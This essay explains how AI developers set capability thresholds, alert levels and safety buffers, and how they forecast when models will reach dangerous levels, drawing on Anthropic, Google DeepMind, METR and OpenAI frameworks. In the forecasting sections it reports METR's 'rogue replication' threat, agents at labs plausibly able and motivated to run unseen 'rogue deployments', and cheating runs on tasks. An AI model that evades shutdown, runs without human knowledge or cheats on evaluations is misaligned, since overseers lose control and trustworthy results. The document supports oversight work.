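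Anthropic's September system card for Mythos 5.1 reported no new survey of this kind. It relied on CoBench, internal measures of progress and the company's everyday use of the model. The latest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed staff surveys and performance data.

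METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, which is below Anthropic's threshold of a sustained doubling because of AI. METR's estimates of the total acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, so the model could be well below the threshold or above it.

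The same threshold has a second condition, the replacement of all research staff, and a model can be near one and far from the other. METR (2026) thinks it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research. A survey that asks employees only about replacement would miss a model that is approaching the threshold by speeding up progress.

### Judgement with and without numbers

Employees have a financial interest in the release of their company's models, so a panel should include outsiders. Adding more people of the same kind helps less than it seems to, because experts who read the same papers and test the same models make similar mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, five experts are only as informative as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent ones, and even a hundred are as informative as slightly fewer than two. M2's team would gain more by replacing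 one of its security specialists with a forecaster or a former intruder.

Expert opinions also go out of date. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, before it finished its larger assessment, and appeared nearly seven weeks later. Experts in the SaferAI pilot gave estimates for models that could reliably solve only fairly short challenges, while 2026 models take over whole practice networks. A developer can keep the anchor from an old panel if attacks and defences have not changed much, but it needs a new probability estimate for each model.

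Although these are good reasons to distrust a figure such as 20%, a developer that does without such figures still has to make a judgement. Anthropic's main reason for finding Mythos Preview below the threshold was one officer's qualitative judgement, based on talking to employees and observing their work. The company called it an informed decision whose basis was "inherently difficult" to make legible. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". He mostly agrees with its decisions but disputes the one on automated research. He also asks what biology score would have triggered the next threshold, which an anchor fixed in advance would specify.

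Other industries also turn to experts when they have little data about disasters. Murray and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants. They also cite research in which the discussion step of the IDEA procedure made answers more accurate. Nobody has yet shown that discussion improves accuracy for AI thresholds, where few questions have had a clear outcome.

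Even so, numbers show how much people disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it "plausible" that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. "Plausible" could mean 15% or 60%. If each side had given a probability, readers could tell whether METR and Anthropic disagreed a little or a lot, and could later check which had been closer.

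## Setting a warning level below the threshold

In the invented example, the experts put the threshold at level 4.0, and M2 is at 2.86. A developer that waits for a model to score 4.0 will probably act too late, because the model may have passed that level months before the test and the safeguards take time to finish. Developers therefore set an alert threshold below the capability threshold, with a safety buffer between the two.

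### What the buffer has to cover

Four things can use up the buffer:

- progress between tests, because a model that just misses the alert threshold can keep improving until the next test, or a better successor can replace it
- better capability elicitation after a test, when users get more out of the same model than the testers did
- measurement error, because the model's score may be too low or the anchor too high
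- the time the developer needs to finish its safeguards after the warning

The team can count everything except error in months, then convert the months into levels:

alert level = anchor − (rate of progress × months to cover) − allowance for error

M2's team tests every four months. It adds to those four months two months' worth of progress for later elicitation gains and three months to finish the safeguards, which take twelve months in all. The total is nine months. The team assumes that models improve by 0.15 levels a month, so the buffer is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 levels and the alert level is 4.0 − 1.35 = 2.65.

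Suppose a model scores 2.64 and just avoids setting off the warning. At the next test, four months later, the best model scores 3.24 and sets it off. Better tools could add 0.30, raising the level to 3.54. Three more months of progress then bring it to 3.99, just as the developer finishes the safeguards.

M2, at 2.86, has set off the warning. This means that a model could cross the threshold before the developer is ready, not that M2 has crossed it. The warning went off because the trial and the expert panel lowered the anchor. With the team's original anchor of level 5, the alert level would have been 3.65, well above M2.

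If the developer had waited for a warning before starting on its safeguards, the buffer would have had to cover all twelve months of that work, bringing it to eighteen months in total. That is 2.7 levels, which would have put the alert level at 1.3. M1, at about level 2, would already have set off the warning.

The team has left the allowance for error at zero to keep the arithmetic simple. As a result, a model whose true level is exactly 2.65, the current alert level, has an even chance of scoring lower and going unnoticed. The combined uncertainty about M2's position and the anchor was 0.46 levels, and subtracting this would lower the alert level to 2.19.

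### Faster progress needs a wider buffer

With the same nine months to cover, the alert level depends heavily on the rate of progress.

| Levels gained per month | Buffer | Alert level | Does M2 set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 3.10 | No |
| 0.15 | 1.35 | 2.65 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 1.80 | 2.20 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 2.70 | 1.30 | Yes |

M2 triggers the warning if the rate is above (4.0 − 2.86) / 9 ≈ 0.127 levels a month. The team's figure of 0.15 is not far above that. If each level takes four times the effective compute of the last and effective compute grows ninefold a year, the rate is about 0.13, barely enough to trigger it.

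A buffer that was wide enough last year can become too narrow if progress speeds up. If progress doubled to 0.30 levels a month and the team left the alert level at 2.65, the buffer would last 4.5 months, only slightly longer than the interval between tests.

Testing more often would let the team use a narrower buffer. Testing every two months would reduce the total to seven months and raise the alert level to 2.95. Full tests are expensive, so developers look for cheaper ways to screen models. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic suggested starting with a simple multiple-choice test and running a thorough evaluation only if the model did well. Google may run lighter tests on later versions of a model it has already assessed.

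A developer can also promise to stop if its safeguards are not ready when the warning goes off. It can then leave the three months for safeguards out of the buffer, which would put M2's alert level at 3.10. The first frameworks relied partly on such promises.

### Buffers measured in effective compute

Anthropic and Google originally stated their buffers as multiples of effective compute. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic set the test interval at a fourfold increase and the buffer at sixfold. In its 2024 framework, Google planned to test after every sixfold increase and sized its buffer to match that interval.

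| Framework | When to test | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | After every 4-fold increase in effective compute, and every 3 months | 6-fold |
| Google, May 2024 | After every 6-fold increase, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6-fold, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After a 4-fold increase, or 6 months of elicitation gains | No figure |
| Google, April 2026 | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and after material gains | Alert thresholds, with no published figure |

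Under Anthropic's 2023 rule, a model that fell just short of the warning level could grow fourfold before the next test, leaving a factor of 6 / 4 = 1.5 before the threshold. Training could continue within this margin while evaluators worked. The margin would last about 2.2 months at ninefold growth a year and about 1.1 months at 81-fold growth. The next version of the policy aimed to complete testing and reach a decision within about a month, so there would have been just enough time even at the faster rate.

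Under Google's rule, sixfold growth between tests could use up the whole buffer, so a model could reach the threshold on the day of its next test. Google partly made up for this by promising warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before getting that close to the threshold.

Neither buffer had to cover the months needed to build safeguards. If a model set off the warning before Anthropic had adequate security, the company would pause training and work out how dangerous the model was. If the model was close to the next risk level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If it had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. Google would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions such as more precise tests.

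Anthropic accounted for elicitation mostly outside the buffer, by counting a model as dangerous if extra work for less than 1% of the original training cost could make it so. This definition already covered what an attacker could gain by stealing the model and spending that much on it.

### Why the fixed multiples did not last

A developer choosing a buffer in effective compute has to know how much dangerous ability a given increase adds, and nobody has shown this. Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested tracking effective compute by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Google used scaling laws, formulas relating a model's performance to its size, data and computation, to estimate that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponded to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. Developers cannot convert either measure directly into the chance that an untrained person succeeds in an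 attack.

If each level on M2's ladder takes four times the effective compute of the last, a sixfold buffer spans log 6 / log 4 ≈ 1.29 levels, close to the 1.35 the team needs. But the factor of four comes from a single pair of models. If the factor is two, the same buffer spans 2.58 levels, nearly twice what the team needs, and if it is ten, the buffer spans 0.78 levels, a little over half of what the team needs.

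Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be. In its version history, Anthropic adds that fixed methods can go out of date as research moves on. The October 2024 policy instead called for informal forecasts of how much a model's scores might rise with further training and elicitation before the next full test. If a model was just below a threshold, a senior officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until safeguards were ready.

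Anthropic kept the fourfold test interval in that policy, but called measuring effective compute "an open research question". The July 2026 version sets no compute interval or buffer, but says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds before the one for automated research.

Another weakness of the multiples is that a model can improve without a larger training run. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. But a model can also improve after pretraining, if developers train it to reason step by step or users let it compute for longer before it answers.

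Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) illustrates how large these gains can be. The lab tested several models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b scored 76.7% on a mathematics competition with reasoning on and 33.3% with it off. On a programming test, it scored 90.8% with reasoning on and 63.7% with it off. The model and its training were the same in both conditions, so its effective compute, as measured during pretraining, did not change.

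Reasoning training can make a similar difference. QwQ-32b, a reasoning model that Alibaba built from its Qwen-2.5 series, scored 70.0% on the same competition, compared with 23.3% for the standard Qwen-2.5 model of the same size.

These tests measure general ability rather than dangerous skills, and the gains were uneven. On GAIA, a test of tasks for an AI assistant, Qwen-3-32b scored lower with reasoning on (26.1%) than with it off (33.9%). A single multiple cannot represent a change that more than doubles one score and lowers another. Anthropic came closest to counting such gains when it set a limit of six months between full tests, using calendar time because it had no better metric.

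The formula for M2 has the same weakness. The team allows two months, or 0.30 levels, for elicitation gains. If a new method of reasoning raised M2 by a whole level, it would be at 3.86. To guard against that, the team has to retest when methods change, even if the next scheduled test is months away.

### Alert thresholds and yellow lines

Google's current framework sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its Critical Capability Levels, to allow for the chance that a model reaches one of those levels before the next full assessment. An alert threshold can draw on test results, expert assessments and other evidence, so it doesn't have to be a single score or a multiple of compute. This lets Google count gains from reasoning or better tools, but it makes it harder for outsiders to determine how far an alert threshold is from its capability level.

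The time the buffer has to cover also varies, because the gap between assessments depends on when Google releases models and how much they improve. Google carries out a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, then repeats it for later versions only if their abilities have improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion.

Google says its tests need to be conservative, because outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting a dangerous ability than its testers do. It makes an exception for thresholds on AI research, because it does not expect anyone else to try significantly harder than its own researchers. For those thresholds, it can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work. M2's team can't rely on internal use in this way, because the people it is worried about are outside the company.

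Measurement error comes in at a later stage. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model may have reached a critical level, it adds a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models. (The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks for a safety margin.)

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's experts assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually includes stronger safeguards. When Google DeepMind revised the framework, it said that it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, as part of normal development (Google DeepMind, 2025).

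The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* recommends Google's Tracked Capability Levels to other companies. These levels serve a different purpose from alert thresholds. They concern a less severe harm, so a model that reaches one may need some safeguards even if it is far from the critical level.

Shanghai AI Lab uses red lines for intolerable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings. Together they define three zones:

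- In the green zone, the developer can release a model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, it has to strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model.
- In the red zone, it has to suspend development, deployment or both.

The laboratory tested 18 models in seven areas of risk and found that none crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed it for persuasion and manipulation, and several reasoning models crossed it for strategic deception or self-replication (copying themselves to other machines). For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone.

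Under this system, a model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger protection immediately, with no separate decision about how close it is to the red line. The drawback is that evaluators cannot measure the distance between the two lines in levels or months, because a red line is an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line is a threat scenario that could contribute to it. A model in the yellow zone could therefore be close to the red line or far from it.

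### How gaps in testing delay the warning

Even a buffer of the right width fails if the tests don't detect that a model has entered it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, calculate how long detection can take. They place dangers on a single scale, y, and assign the tests a detection rate, r(y), at each level. A higher rate means evaluators are more likely to notice a danger of that level if the model has it. The evaluators' estimate of how dangerous the model is equals the highest level they have detected.

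If the model's true level has risen from a line y* to a higher level y_t, the probability that the evaluators have still not noticed the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from y* to y_t.

With a constant rate k, the chance of missing the crossing is exp(−k × (y_t − y*)). It shrinks as the model moves further past the line, and shrinks faster when the tests are more sensitive.

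In an illustration by Bova and colleagues, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and models gain one point per time step. With a detection rate of 2, evaluators notice the crossing after half a step on average. With a rate of 0.5, they have a just under 10% chance of never noticing it, and otherwise take 1.5 steps on average.

The results get worse when testing is uneven. If the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has had time to build harder tests, the chance of missing the crossing altogether is about 10% with the better tests and 40% with the weaker ones. If the threshold itself is well above level 6, that chance is above 80%.

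Concentrating all the good tests above level 6 increases the average delay by about one step, and evaluators badly underestimate the model until it reaches those levels. Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators should divide their effort between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers.

M2's team mainly needs to know how likely a model is to cross the whole buffer, from 2.65 to 4.0, undetected. With a detection rate of 2 per level, the probability is exp(−2 × 1.35) ≈ 7%. With a rate of 0.5, it is about 51%. The team therefore needs plenty of tasks between the alert level and the anchor, as well as below the alert level. If its tests are sparse there, it also needs a nonzero allowance for error.

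These detection rates are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that real ones are hard to estimate. Their model also assumes that tests never produce false alarms, whereas a developer using real tests has to decide whether a warning is false.

### The warning that Gemini models kept setting off

Google DeepMind has had to make that decision repeatedly for its cyber threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached the alert threshold, but the company judged each to be below the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger cyber abilities than Gemini 3 Pro, but the outcome was the same, according to a passage from its model card that ConductAtlas reproduces.

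A well-set alert threshold can still produce several alerts in a row. M2's buffer is nine months wide, so successors released in the next few months should also set off the warning while still below the critical level. Only about three months passed between the model cards for Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. If alerts continue for much longer than nine months, either the models are improving more slowly than expected or the developer is judging the critical level too leniently.

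The alerts stopped showing how far models were from the capability threshold. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly twice as many of the hard challenges as the Gemini 2.5 models, but the reported result was the same for both. A second alert threshold, triggered when a model first completed a challenge in Google DeepMind's newer and harder set, would have shown readers when the distance had shrunk again.

Under Google's framework, another possible response is to raise the alert threshold if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the critical level. Google says this is meant to keep the buffer appropriate. There is a good case for allowing it, because developers set alert thresholds before they know much about the models that will reach them. A warning set too low takes experts' time away from more dangerous models, and staff may stop taking it seriously if every model triggers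 it. Google can also lower the threshold if progress is so fast that the buffer has become too narrow.

The danger is what Bova and colleagues call motivated reasoning, in which developers, often close to a deadline, dismiss early warnings as false positives and then work to justify the dismissal. New tests can make this worse if the developer designs them to show that the model is safe. Bova and colleagues were not writing about Google, but its rule leaves room for the problem. The company itself judges whether a model is distant, without a published figure, just after its own warning suggested the model may be close.

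Anthropic's 2023 policy also let the company replace a warning test that proved too conservative, but under stricter conditions than Google's rule. The company had to pause training if its safeguards were not ready, confirm that the model was not close to the next risk level, build new tests and publish an amended policy before training resumed. Its board had to approve the amendment. Google's rule does not require a pause or a public amendment.

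Gemini 3 Pro still set off the cyber alert after Google revised its framework. It did not set off the biological and chemical alert, but that result is harder to interpret because Google had just rewritten the critical level.

The formula helps distinguish a justified change from a convenient one, because any new alert level has to come from a new value for one of its terms. M2's team could raise the alert level to 2.95, above M2's score, by testing every two months instead of every four, and outsiders could check that it was doing so. Lowering the team's estimate of progress from 0.15 to 0.12 levels a month would raise the alert level to 2.92, but the team would need results from more models to support the lower estimate. The fact that M2 set off the warning is not evidence for either change, so for now the team is leaving the alert level at 2.65.

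## Estimating the time left from the rate of progress

The alert level of 2.65 depends on the assumption that models improve by 0.15 levels a month. M2's team can use the same rate to estimate when a model will reach the threshold itself, and whether the team will finish the remaining three months of work on its safeguards before then.

### From a gap to a date

If models gain about the same amount every month, the time left is the remaining distance divided by the rate:

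months left = (anchor − current level) / levels gained per month

M2 is at level 2.86 and the experts' best estimate of the anchor is 4.0, which leaves a gap of 1.14 levels. At 0.15 levels per month, the developer's best model should reach the threshold in 1.14 / 0.15 = 7.6 months. That model will probably be a successor to M2.

Some measures grow exponentially instead. A model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, has tended to double at fairly regular intervals, so evaluators count doublings:

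months left = doubling time × log₂(horizon at the threshold / current horizon)

If the horizon is two hours and the threshold is 16 hours, three doublings remain. They take 12 months if each takes four months, and 21 months if each takes seven.

Both formulas need an anchor and a rate, and the team is unsure of either value. It thinks the anchor is between 3.5 and 4.5 and the rate is between 0.10 and 0.25 levels a month. The table gives the months left for each combination.

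| Anchor | 0.10 levels a month | 0.15 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 4.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| 4.5 | 16.4 | 10.9 | 6.6 |

The full range of estimates runs from 2.6 to 16.4 months. With the rate fixed at 0.15, uncertainty about the anchor produces a spread of 6.7 months (4.3 to 10.9). With the anchor fixed at 4.0, uncertainty about the rate produces a spread of 6.8 months (4.6 to 11.4). Because the two spreads are almost equal, a larger human trial, which would reduce uncertainty about the anchor, would improve the forecast about as much as a longer record of past models.

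The extreme corners of the table are unlikely because both guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. If each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, an 80% range for the date is very roughly 3.5 to 13 months. That leaves the developer just enough time. But the experts also suspected that better tools could raise M2 by half a level. If so, the gap would be 0.64 levels and the central estimate would fall to 4.3 months.

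### METR's forecasts for two OpenAI models

Explicit estimates of this kind are rare, but METR made two in 2025, for OpenAI's GPT-5 and its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered two dangers. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise sets off very rapid progress. The other was "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire the resources to run without people and evade attempts to shut them down.

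GPT-5 had a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. METR concluded that further incremental development was unlikely to bring about either danger, and defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than that from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5. That definition is circular because it assumes a limit on how much models will improve, which is what the forecast is about. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR acknowledged this and forecast a fixed period of six months instead.

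GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of two hours and 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to five hours and 50 minutes. METR resampled its data many times, and each time calculated a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a starting horizon for this one. It moved the starting point back 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before release. For its worst case, it took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting forecasts, which was 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most other ways of extrapolating the trend would give a horizon below 20 hours.

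METR said that a 20-hour horizon was still below the danger threshold, but did not say where the threshold was. Its forecast therefore gave only a minimum time to the threshold, which was more than six months if the trend held. On the central trends, reaching even 20 hours would take longer than that. It was log₂(20 / 2.7) ≈ 2.9 doublings away, or about 12 months at four months per doubling and 20 months at seven.

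The argument that 20 hours was still safe relied on judgement about how test results carry over to real work. METR had found that AI agents generally do better on software tests than in messier settings. Some could solve hour-long programming tasks but still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR also reasoned that, at least in some areas, reviewing and correcting AI-written code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. People who have to do that review cannot become ten times as fast, so a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight.

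METR acknowledged the forecast's weak points. The forecast assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power, and it depended on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified. METR had also been making such projections for only about eight months.

The measurement was also uncertain. Counting cheating runs as successes and dropping seven faulty tasks would have raised the horizon to about five hours and 15 minutes. That is almost one doubling, so those two choices alone could bring the date forward by four to seven months. METR thought even the higher figure was far from concerning.

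### What later models reached

METR's estimates for OpenAI's next models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, were both about six and a half hours, well under its worst-case projection of 13 hours and 25 minutes. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came close to that projection in February 2026, two months before the date it was made for, with a central estimate of about 12 hours. The comparison is rough because the projection covered only OpenAI's models and METR had since revised its task set.

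METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the same test can't be used to find out when models passed 20 hours. The limit was already visible in 2025, when METR calculated that an imaginary agent matching the best model on each task would score only about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours without the faulty tasks. The worst case for April 2026 was therefore close to the most that the tests could measure.

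METR's newer assessments rely more on access to the companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its first Frontier Risk Report, which studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. This is consistent with the 2025 forecast, because starting a rogue deployment is much easier than sustaining one against determined opposition, but it suggests that models had moved closer to that threshold.

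METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic is relevant to the other danger. METR found that AI progress at the company was about twice as fast as before. That is well short of the tenfold speedup in the 2025 threshold, but the threshold concerned the speed of researchers, not the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, less than a year away. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

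### Doubling times for cyberattack

METR's horizons mostly concern software work, so M2's team would learn more from a trend in hacking tasks. CSIS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found such a trend in May 2026, with the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete on their own doubling every few months.

The estimate depends heavily on the doubling time. A threshold three doublings away is nine months off if the doubling time is three months, and 15 months off if it is five months. Length also isn't the only thing that makes an attack hard. A short intrusion into a well-defended network may be harder than a long one into a neglected network, so evaluators can use a trend in task length to estimate when a model will reach a threshold only if they have first expressed the threshold as a length.

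### Combining many tests into one index

A single test eventually saturates, which ends its trend line. An index can outlast its tests because evaluators can add new tests as old ones become too easy. The research group Epoch AI publishes a widely used index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the index's newer statistical method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

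Anthropic also uses the index. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), discusses the company's trends on it. METR's October assessment used a version of the index that included unreleased Anthropic models. According to Mowshowitz, METR's estimate that the pace doubled compares the period since October 2025 with the 19 months before it, and the estimate's interval is about 1.3 to 3 times. For M2, a factor of 1.3 would raise the rate from 0.15 to 0.195 levels a month and leave 5.8 months, while a factor of 3 would leave 2.5 months.

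The same data can also fit more than one explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, matched the data quite well. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump with Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that the model may have used more computing power than the trend would predict. If so, later models may return to a slower pace. The analysis also warns that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the company's own scores on the index.

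A one-time jump and a faster trend lead to very different forecasts. Suppose a third of the recent gain behind M2's rate came from a single increase in model size that the developer cannot soon repeat. The lasting rate would then be 0.10 levels a month instead of 0.15, and the time left would be 11.4 months instead of 7.6.

An index measures how fast models are improving, but the first formula also needs the score that corresponds to significant help for an untrained attacker, which the index doesn't provide. To find that score, M2's team would have to test several models on both its own ladder and the index, and then check that scores on the two rise together.

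### OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a scale that does not use benchmark questions at all. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models process text in units called tokens, and the logarithm of perplexity is

log-perplexity = −average of log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, so lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because they measure it straight after pretraining.

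In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they have reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A week later, OpenAI called for shared safety standards more broadly in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants to use perplexity alongside other tests and has not specified the first threshold.

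The rate of progress can change sharply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the same held-out data from the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A threshold 0.1 below the current value would be about four and a half years away at the old rate but less than eight months away at the new one.

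Whether the new rate will last depends on its cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the drop is catching up, and the average since late 2022, roughly 0.05 a year, may be a better guide. At that rate, the limit would be about two years away. The drop could also be a measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this explanation but notes that the held-out dataset is small.

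Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. For example, two hypothetical models could be equally good at predicting words, each with a loss of 0.98 per word. If the first uses 1.2 tokens per word and the second uses 1.4, their losses per token are 0.82 and 0.70, so only the second seems to have reached Pachocki's range. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem, but the companies would still have to test on the same text.

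A developer could also manipulate the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear further from a limit than it was. They think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing progress.

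### What perplexity leaves out

The most serious gap is that pretraining loss and perplexity miss the gains a model makes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Mowshowitz adds that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. An evaluator who tracked only perplexity over those years would have seen almost no progress, even though the models had learned to reason through long problems.

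Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress perplexity misses in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as at the open frontier (interval 35 to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models. If it does, perplexity misses about half of general progress, and a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of that progress. The cap could slow progress even less, since developers would have more reason to put effort into reinforcement learning.

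Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. For estimating distance to a threshold, loss may be most useful as an early signal, because a developer can measure it before the later stages of training. An unusually large drop is then a reason to test sooner.

### When general progress misses the dangerous skill

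Even a perfect measure of general ability could give the wrong date for a particular threshold, because skills improve at different speeds. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America explains. In METR's November tests, models still fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. CSIS similarly contrasts cyberattacks, which happen entirely on computers, with biological weapons, which also require materials and laboratory work.

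Skills can diverge within one field too, as Irregular found when GPT-6 Astra improved at exploiting flaws but hardly at all at evading detection. If an attack needs every skill, the slowest one determines the date:

months left = the largest value of (required level − current level) / rate, across the required skills

Suppose the hospital attack requires evasion at level 4.0, and M2's evasion is at 2.4 and improves by 0.08 levels a month. M2 will need 20 months to reach the required level, so the overall estimate of 7.6 months is much too short. The overall estimate can also be too long if developers start training directly on the missing skill, or if the attacker can already do that part. A general index is therefore safest as a check on a skill-by-skill forecast. If the index starts rising faster and the skill doesn't, the team should find out whether its tests have stopped registering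 progress.

### How well trends have predicted progress

In 2025, extrapolation from a steady trend did better than a forecast of a sudden jump. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes an earlier expectation of very fast progress that year, with a horizon of perhaps eight hours by the time of GPT-5. GPT-5 fell well short of that. The doubling time did shorten, from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, which raised growth from 3.9 times a year to 6.5.

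Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of eight hours about half a year later. Two models released close together can give almost any rate of progress, so they aren't a sensible basis for a forecast. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon grew at a rate that would have doubled it in about 14 months. From GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to Opus 4.6, it doubled about every five weeks.

Combining data from different companies can also mislead. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, separates the ECI trend by developer. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. The writer suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may come from the same shift to reasoning models, made later. Someone who saw two accelerations of the whole industry would expect more of them, but might not after learning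 that each company had sped up once.

Different measures disagree on when a trend changed. OpenAI's perplexity record shows a sharp break in 2026, but the ECI and a second index, MCI, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that the measures disagree because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

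Results on single tests can jump without warning, as they did when GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, the practice network that GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved. On M2's fitted curve, going from 10% to 90% success on a task takes about 2.5 levels, or almost 17 months at the usual rate. A change that large between successive models means either that progress was much faster than usual or that a single obstacle had been blocking the rest of the task. If there is such an obstacle on the way to a threshold, extrapolating a smooth trend will give a date that is too late.

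Gradual acceleration is easier to allow for. If M2's rate of 0.15 levels a month doubled over each year, the remaining 1.14 levels would take 6.3 months instead of 7.6. For a threshold three levels away, the estimate would fall from 20 months to 13.3. The more distant the threshold, the more the forecast depends on whether progress speeds up.

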